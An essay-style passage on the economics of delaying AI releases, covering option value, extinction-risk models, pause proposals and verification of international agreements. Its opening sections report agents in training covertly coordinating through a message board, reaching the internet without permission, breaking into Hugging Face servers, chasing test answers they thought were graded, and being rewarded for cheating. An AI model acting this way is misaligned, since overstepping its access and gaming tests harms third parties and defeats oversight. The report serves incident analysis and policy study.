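The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was far more serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

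- **12 May:** An agent in training left a message for other agents in a system that supplied software packages. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart later used the system as a message board.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.
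- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity put the package system out of service. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the hacking tests. Agents soon created another message board.
- **10–13 July:** Agents found exposed Hugging Face passwords and used unknown software flaws to break into its systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the intrusion.

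The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating.

OpenAI learned from the incident that separate agents could organise themselves, share discoveries and adopt one another's goals, which it had not learned from its planned tests. The message board and the unauthorised internet access were visible in May, so OpenAI might have learned much of this by halting then, without letting its models attack Hugging Face.

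The interruption in early July was a poor opportunity to learn because the leaders who handled it didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the damaged system and removed passwords, then restarted the tests. The people in charge may learn very little from a delay if they don't have the evidence that others in the company have seen.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. However, OpenAI improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, so it may work less well on a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the earlier weeks in which OpenAI might have learned enough to prevent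 the intrusion.

### How far tests can replace use

Gans's model separates learning in the laboratory from learning through use. The Hugging Face incident involved both, since the agents were being tested but their actions affected real systems. A company that tests a capable model in a poorly sealed environment is already taking some of the risk it hoped to study.

Even a well-sealed test may not cover the behaviour that matters. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and METR says its tasks no longer reliably measure the longest horizons. OpenAI likewise concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. Longer tests would help, but a company may have to run an agent for a week to learn what it will do in a week.

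Models can also reason about the test itself. During the Hugging Face incident, many agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. The test instructions described the environment as simulated, with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away the evidence that the systems were real. A model may act more recklessly if it mistakes real systems for a test. It might also behave better than it would in ordinary use if it recognises a test, which would make the results falsely reassuring.

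Different tests can also produce opposite results. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face incident to create traps for its models. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of these tests, whereas Astra never did. But according to Origo, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task in simulated hacking tests. OpenAI's result is good evidence of how its models would behave in a repeat of the incident, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in other situations.

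### What the record implies for L

The record doesn't provide a value for L. It omits harms that nobody noticed, and companies may not disclose delays that taught them nothing. Dividing the number of useful delays by the number of known delays would therefore give too high a figure.

It does suggest how to estimate L for a particular decision. L is the chance that three things happen during a delay: the harm or an early sign of it appears, someone recognises what it means, and that person can change the decision in time. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, signs appeared and a team noticed them, but OpenAI didn't respond in time. Better tests would not have raised L much if OpenAI had ignored their results too. It has since introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

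In the worked example, delaying a wholly irreversible step is worthwhile if L is above one sixth. A company about to publish a model's weights could reasonably expect L to be above that for faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, which ordinary tests revealed before release. It should be less confident about behaviour that appears only when many agents work together for days. L for such behaviour may be close to zero however long the company waits, unless it uses the delay to run a sealed trial in which many agents work together for that long.

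## How much present cost is justified

The right-hand side of the inequality B < p × H × L × R is also the most that a company or government should give up to delay a step it would otherwise take now. In the worked example, if there is an even chance that waiting reveals the harm and no chance of reversal, this maximum is 0.2 × 300 × 0.5 × 1 = 30, whereas delaying means giving up 10.

| Change to the example | Most to pay for delay | Worth paying 10? |
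|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Yes |
| Any one factor halved | 15 | Yes |
| Any two factors halved | 7.5 | No |
| All four factors halved | 1.9 | No |
| L is zero | 0 | No |

Because the factors multiply, modest errors compound quickly. An analyst who estimates each of the four factors at double its true value will set the price sixteen times too high.

A delay that yields no information is worth nothing, however large H is. If H were 3,000 and L were zero, acting now would have an expected value of 10 + 80 − 600 = −510, so the company should drop the step or find a way to make it safer. Even perfect information would be worth no more than the expected gain of 80, whether H is 3,000 or 3 billion.

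### The investment threshold

Dixit and Pindyck worked out a similar price for a firm that can invest at any time. The firm can pay a sunk cost, I, for a project whose value, V, moves up and down at random. It should wait until V reaches

**V\* = I × β/(β − 1)**

where

β = 1/2 − (r − d)/σ² + √([(r − d)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of the project's value, a measure of how much it typically moves in a year. The payout rate, d, is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. The firm gives up this income while it waits.

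In the standard case, r and d are both 4% and σ is 20%. Then β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the firm should invest only when the project is worth twice its cost. The usual net present value rule would accept any project worth more than its cost. Doubling the volatility σ alone raises the threshold to about 3.7 times the cost. Doubling the payout rate d alone lowers it to about 1.4 times, because the firm then forgoes more income by waiting.

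AI breaks several of the assumptions behind these figures:

- The firm can estimate volatility from past prices. Nobody has a comparable record for the harm that AI systems might do.
- The value changes in small steps. News about AI can come as a jump, as when testers find that a model can break into well-protected systems.
- The firm learns as much by waiting as by investing.
- The firm knows the sunk cost and pays it. The irreversible cost of releasing a model is uncertain and falls largely on other people.
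- The opportunity never expires, and no rival can take it.

A government therefore shouldn't require AI's benefits to be exactly twice its costs. But it can still require an irreversible step to do better than break even, by a margin that grows with uncertainty and shrinks as the losses from delay rise.

### A price for genetically modified crops

The economist Justus Wesseler and colleagues used the investment threshold to study genetically modified crops. Regulators could estimate the benefits to farmers but not the permanent damage to nature. Wesseler therefore asked how large that damage could be before it became a mistake to approve a crop at once:

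**Maximum tolerable irreversible cost = reversible benefits ÷ [β/(β − 1)] + irreversible benefits**

Reversible benefits are those that stop if farmers abandon the crop. An irreversible benefit might be avoiding permanent damage from pesticides. With a threshold of 2, reversible benefits of 100 and irreversible benefits of 5 would justify irreversible costs of up to 55.

*Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2004) applies this method to the EU's halt on new approvals. It estimates that keeping herbicide-tolerant sugar beet out of the EU meant giving up about €169 million a year in private benefits. The halt was still justified if the average household valued the possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more.

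The method gives people a definite figure to argue about, though it doesn't reveal the true cost. A government could likewise ask how much permanent harm would outweigh the expected benefits of publishing a model's weights. The answer would be less reliable than for sugar beet, because the benefits, like the harm, are hard to estimate.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the main example, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

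Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that threshold is 10.

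How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5. Since a year of life is already worth six times yearly consumption, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones admits that both risk figures are made up, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for choosing a date.

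When γ is above 1, consumption can raise a person's wellbeing only up to a limit. At γ = 2, an average American's wellbeing is 6 on Jones's scale and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. Someone offered infinite wealth at once should therefore refuse if accepting carries more than a one in seven chance of death. At γ = 3, the threshold is one in thirteen. But Jones finds that people may reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

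Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI raises growth to 30% a year. Nobody in the model learns anything or makes AI safer. The pause is worthwhile only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. It raises the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27%, but lowers that value by about 0.4% in some cases. Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause, so the original table of those lengths is unreliable.

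### How much to spend on making AI safer

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year.

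In the main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For the United States, that is more than $4 trillion a year.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
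|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

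If spending reduces risk more effectively than in the main case, the best amount to spend is lower, because a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also zero if the risk is only 0.1% and every other assumption stays the same.

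These results give good reason to spend more than a token amount, but they don't reliably show how much to spend. Nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, especially if there are too few trained researchers to use it. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact figure.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for accepting much larger risks. He compares building AI that far surpasses people to having a risky operation for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of other causes. His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist.

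An average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The limit would stay high even with much less optimism about medicine. It would fall from 97% to 77% if a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise left life expectancy at 40.

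The choice is different if people can launch later, when the technology is safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety research lowers the risk of launching by a constant percentage a year. Solving the model shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)**

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which the risk falls. At that point, another year of safety research would no longer make up for the people who would die in the meantime.

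If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people should launch after eight months, when it reaches about 19%. The wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. With the same starting risk, they should launch immediately if it falls by 1% a year, after 2.6 years if it falls by 50%, and after 1.3 years if it falls by 90%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds further assumptions one by one. With the risk falling by 10% a year, they change the best delay as follows:

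| Assumptions, each added to those above | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| People are mildly risk-averse about the length and quality of their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because the extra centuries of life count for less, but the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. Risk aversion in the last row is 0.26, far below the 1 to 3 that Jones uses. The two aren't directly comparable, since Jones's figures describe attitudes to consumption, but the difference helps explain why Bostrom accepts risks that most of Jones's hypothetical societies would refuse.

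The acceptable risk depends even more on whose survival counts. Suppose the aim is to preserve humanity, other dangers threaten it with extinction at a rate of 0.1% a year, and superintelligence would remove those dangers. Setting m₀ to 0.001 and m₁ to zero in the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20%, people should now wait 29 years instead of eight months. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also compares the risk of launching with the other dangers humanity faces. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and warned that selfish decision-makers would accept more risk.

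In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it in support of acceleration, even though its calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Quoting the 97% figure without those limits misuses it.

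### Learning about a danger and reducing it

Houlden's pause and Bostrom's basic model are entirely about making AI safer, which can justify a delay but adds nothing to quasi-option value.

The worked example can include both learning and repairs. Let F be the chance that work done during the delay removes the harm, assuming that a repair prevents the loss of 300 but adds no other benefit. For a wholly irreversible step, delay pays when

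**B < p × H × [L + F × (1 − L)]**

If the company has a 20% chance of repairing the fault and will learn nothing, the right-hand side is 60 × 0.2 = 12, so the delay is just worth its cost of 10. If it also has a 50% chance of discovering the harm, the right-hand side is 60 × 0.6 = 36. The combined chance is 60% rather than 70% because the company doesn't need to discover a fault that it has already repaired.

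Someone who defends a delay should say which kind of benefit they expect, because repairs can be valuable even if the release date is fixed.

Bostrom separates the two in a more detailed model, in which developers can study a finished system before deploying it. They do not know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails the test equals the remaining risk.

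The tests lengthen the average delay in some scenarios and shorten it in others:

- In one, the average delay rises from 3.9 to 5.1 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%.
- In another, the delay falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Safe systems reach people sooner, which more than makes up for the extra risk.

Testing raises expected wellbeing by 3.6% in the first case and 3% in the second, but by less than 2% in the other six. Bostrom explains that the gains are small partly because the model's tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. A government that fixes the length of a delay in advance loses some of this benefit, because it can't release a safe system early or hold back a dangerous one for longer.

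Bostrom also assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where developers take five years to build AGI and the risk at the start is 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If safety research didn't speed up once the system was built, there would be less reason to wait until then to pause.

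### What a year's delay would cost

In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated a gain of only about 1% for the United States over a similar period. If a delay pushed all these gains back by a year, the total loss over the decade would be about 7% of one year's world output on the first estimate, or about 1% of one year's US output on the second.

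Goldman Sachs earns fees from technology companies that raise money, so it benefits from enthusiasm about AI. Acemoglu has no product to sell but has often argued that people exaggerate the benefits of automation. Both estimates also predate AI agents that can work for hours on their own, so they may now be too low.

The next table applies the inequality to these figures, using Jones's values of $10 million per life and $85,000 of output per person. It assumes that a year's delay postpones all of AI's economic benefits but none of its medical benefits. The last two columns show how large L × R must be to justify the delay.

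| Chance that AI kills everyone | p × H per person | If a year's delay costs 7% of output ($5,950) | If it costs 1% of output ($850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | Above 6% | AI isn't worth the risk at all |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | Above 60% | Above 9% |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | Delay never pays | Above 85% |

In the top right-hand case, a permanent 1% gain in output is worth about $21,000 per person at a 4% discount rate, much less than the $100,000 expected loss. People should then make AI safer or do without it, and the cost of a year's delay hardly matters.

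Medical benefits could matter more than economic ones. Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He runs Anthropic, which would profit from wide use of its models in medicine. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Delaying AI by a year would cause that many deaths only if AI could otherwise have prevented every death from the start. Bostrom accepts that new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world.

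About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by 0.009 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $900 per person, slightly more than the lower estimate of lost output. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the loss would be $9,000, more than the higher estimate. These figures may be too high, because many of those who die are old and the $10 million is meant for someone with decades left to live.

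Most actual proposals would delay much less than this. A pause in training new models would let doctors and researchers keep using the existing ones, so B would include only the extra benefits of the next generation. But a pause can also do harm that none of these figures include. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For instance, computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards, or a pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept a later one.

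### Tiny chances of vast harms and benefits

A common objection to this kind of arithmetic is that it lets imaginary disasters outweigh everything else. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it amounts to an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With enough future lives at stake, H could justify any cost today. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger promises a fantastic reward in return for a wallet. A big enough reward makes it seem right to hand over the wallet, however implausible the promise.

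People can use the same argument to favour speed. If AI could lead to a vast and happy civilisation, the loss from delaying it might look unlimited too. Houlden notes that if there is no limit to the wellbeing people can get from consumption, a chance of infinite growth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones's limit on wellbeing counters the claim about infinite wealth, because a person whose wellbeing is 6 and can never exceed 7 shouldn't gamble everything to reach 7. It doesn't counter the claim about future lives, because it doesn't limit how many people there will be. An analyst could also limit the total value of all lives, but then saving a second billion people would count for less than saving the first, which many would find hard to accept.

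A second reply is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is difficult to choose the threshold. If regulators ignored every risk below one in a million, a company could divide a dangerous project into many small steps, each with a risk just below that threshold.

A better reply follows from the inequality. A vast H does not raise L, and it is hard to say what test could detect a one-in-a-trillion danger in time. Delay might also cause a catastrophe, for example by leaving the technology to a less careful developer. If delay has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, nobody can tell whether that is larger than the chance that delay causes extinction, and multiplying both chances by an enormous number doesn't help.

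Delay also usually postpones a good future instead of preventing it, which weakens the claim about vast benefits. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose roughly a billionth of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, optimal adoption similarly falls almost to zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who will die during the delay, so Bostrom's argument for speed is strongest when only existing people count.

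Governments can also justify substantial spending without counting future generations. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent argument from the value of the distant future would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think democratic governments can't base policy on it, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. At $10 million per life, for example, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 per person, which would justify spending up to about $3.4 billion to remove that risk for the whole United States.

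The objection is also weak against people who think the danger is substantial. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of 2% and 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 may be wrong, but they are far too large to dismiss as Pascal's mugging.

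## Building the ability to act later

In Arrow and Fisher's model, a government keeps its options open just by leaving the forest alone. It already has officials who can read the biologists' findings and the legal power to act on them. Governments that put off decisions about AI often have neither. A legislature that delays an AI law can still pass one later, but that option is worth little if nobody in government knows what the latest models can do. Governments have to spend money to create a useful option before they need it.

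Keeping an option requires the government to give up only B in the inequality, which is its loss from waiting. Creating one also takes money and time. A government that starts hiring experts when a crisis begins may not have them until the crisis is over.

### What waiting achieves without capacity

L depends partly on whether anyone acts on a warning, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. To act on a warning, a government needs information about the harm, staff who understand it and the legal power to stop it.

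Suppose the developer in the worked example agrees to delay its irreversible step for a year while the government investigates. If the government lacks any of the three, the developer will go ahead when the year ends. Going ahead at once is worth 30, and waiting is worth 20 + 60L. Suppose also that the government has an independent 40% chance of having each of the three, and could raise each chance to 80%.

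| What the government improves | L | Value of waiting | Gain over going ahead at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 24 | None |
| One of the three | 13% | 28 | None |
| Two of the three | 26% | 35 | 5 |
| All three | 51% | 51 | 21 |

Improving only one of them has no benefit here, because the developer should still go ahead at once. A law that makes companies send reports does little good if nobody can interpret the reports or act on them.

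If a government were certain to discover the harm and stop it, waiting would be worth 80, so its capacity to do this can't be worth more than 50 for this one decision. The same staff can work on many decisions, which makes them worth more.

The US government had to improvise in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that its abilities were similar to Fable 5's. So the government could act quickly, but for Fable 5 it used a trade measure that also cut off every American customer.

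### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, call their strategy for this problem "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build the ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
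2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The second assumption is a reason not to write detailed rules yet, and the third is a reason not to rely on the market forever. Winter and Bullock point out that few people would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, though they also think it would have been foolish to write detailed rules before anyone was developing such weapons. The fourth assumption separates their strategy from simply waiting, but it also creates a difficulty, because an office that takes four years to build will be ready too late if the shortest forecasts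 are right. Governments that take those forecasts seriously should begin with what they can set up in months, such as reporting duties and temporary transfers of outside experts.

Many of the proposed measures would give governments information. A *reporting duty* makes companies privately tell an agency about their tests and security, and a *transparency duty* makes them publish their safety policies. Reports can go into more detail because rivals don't see them. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock would also require independent audits, and they want the government to confirm that companies can share certain safety information without breaking competition law.

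Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not people who report a danger that breaks no law. Yet a developer could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. A bill from US Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who disclose such dangers to the government.

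Winter and Bullock propose better pay and faster hiring for staff, and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock recommend giving the American center a permanent legal basis and more money to test models.

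For legal power, they favour definitions that an agency can update. They also favour *if-then commitments*, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require outside approval for a release only after some model has proved able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

Two of their measures protect options that governments already have. One is better security against the theft of model weights, since a government gains much less by holding back a dangerous model that a foreign rival already has. The other is to leave state AI laws in force until a federal rule replaces them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a replacement might take a long time.

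### Is almost any price worth paying?

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of some good effect on such an important technology would be worth it a thousand times over.

Whether that is true depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a measure costs the US government $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working. At $10 million per life, it pays for itself if success would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about six in a million. That threshold is low enough to support spending far more than governments do now. But to repay its cost a thousand times over, a successful measure would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. If the total risk is 1%, as in Jones's main case, the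 measure would have to remove more than half of it.

A measure may also backfire, and high stakes magnify the harm as much as the benefit. Suppose the $1 billion measure would lower the risk by ten in a million if it worked. A 5% chance of that is worth $1.7 billion. If there is also a 2% chance that the measure raises the risk by twenty in a million, its expected value falls to about $340 million, and the government should not buy it. Winter and Bullock warn governments about counterproductive measures, but these are often hard to identify in advance. For instance, collecting detailed reports on dangerous models in one agency could make them easier for spies to find.

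A measure that returns three times its cost is still a mistake if the same money would return ten times as much in preparing for pandemics. For AI, the scarcest resource may be people. Few researchers can design a good test of a dangerous ability, and a government that doubles its salaries may just hire them away from companies' safety teams or independent evaluators.

Political capital is scarcer still. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters of a bill he rejects would need 40 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They can't win those votes for every measure on the list, so they have to choose. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory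 incident reporting might win such majorities.

Winter and Bullock are therefore right that governments spend too little, but "almost unlimited" is the wrong guide because governments can't use it to rank the measures. Ranking them is the main task, since staff and votes are limited.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

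Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, this one doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. That helped it attract people who disagree about whether AI should slow down now, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote of the capacity to coordinate, "Maybe we never need to use it", but thought it urgent to start building it. According to a tally in the same article, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, so the letter is better evidence of what some senior people think than of opinion across the companies.

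Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objects that the letter plays down the danger. In his view, better security and oversight would be no use once AI systems were improving themselves. Zvi replies that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on the size of the risk. This is a fair defence of a request for tools, but it leaves open what evidence would justify using them, and people who agree to build them may still disagree about when to use them.

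They may also disagree about what the brake is. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody develops a good one first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. They published their proposals after about a week's work and call them tentative.

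American competition law is a further obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a promise among rival companies to develop AI more slowly could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. An exemption for approved safety agreements is close to a pure option, because it would cost little and be useful only if companies wanted to slow down.

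Four months after the letter, the tools were still mostly proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and he welcomes a new US–China hotline for AI incidents. Neither measure would let anyone slow all developers at once. He now wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. One possible limit, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, is a 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

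### What verification would need

An international slowdown also requires each country to check that the others are complying. Suspicion is already high. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China has voiced concern that American calls to slow down are a way to stop it catching up.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

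- The declared models and their outputs came from the computing work that the country reported.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
- The country has accounted for all the work in its known data centres.
- It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this, which would largely work independently of one another.

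| Method | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to develop the taps and the analysis, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
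| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Tests that catch faked work, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
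| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. The first three need substantial research, and until that is done a determined government could probably get round them. Progress since 2025 has been in research rather than in working systems. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip, and still describes AI verification as a newly emerged field.

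Governments might start with a narrower agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the tasks of locating chips, confirming that known chips aren't running a large training project, and confirming that test results are authentic. None of these tasks would show that a rule makes AI safer. For example, inspectors can confirm that a company stayed below a limit on computing power even if the limit is set at the wrong level.

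*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how better tools could prolong a pause. In its model, two rival countries can sustain a pause until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either of them more than it gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, the pause can last until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on assumed numbers, but the mechanism is a good reason to develop monitoring tools before an agreement begins. Otherwise, part of the limited pause would pass while engineers built them.

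Verification could expose trade secrets or give too much power to whoever controls the monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any device that can switch chips off as well as observe them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that published research on verification could help cheats evade it.

### Objections from both sides

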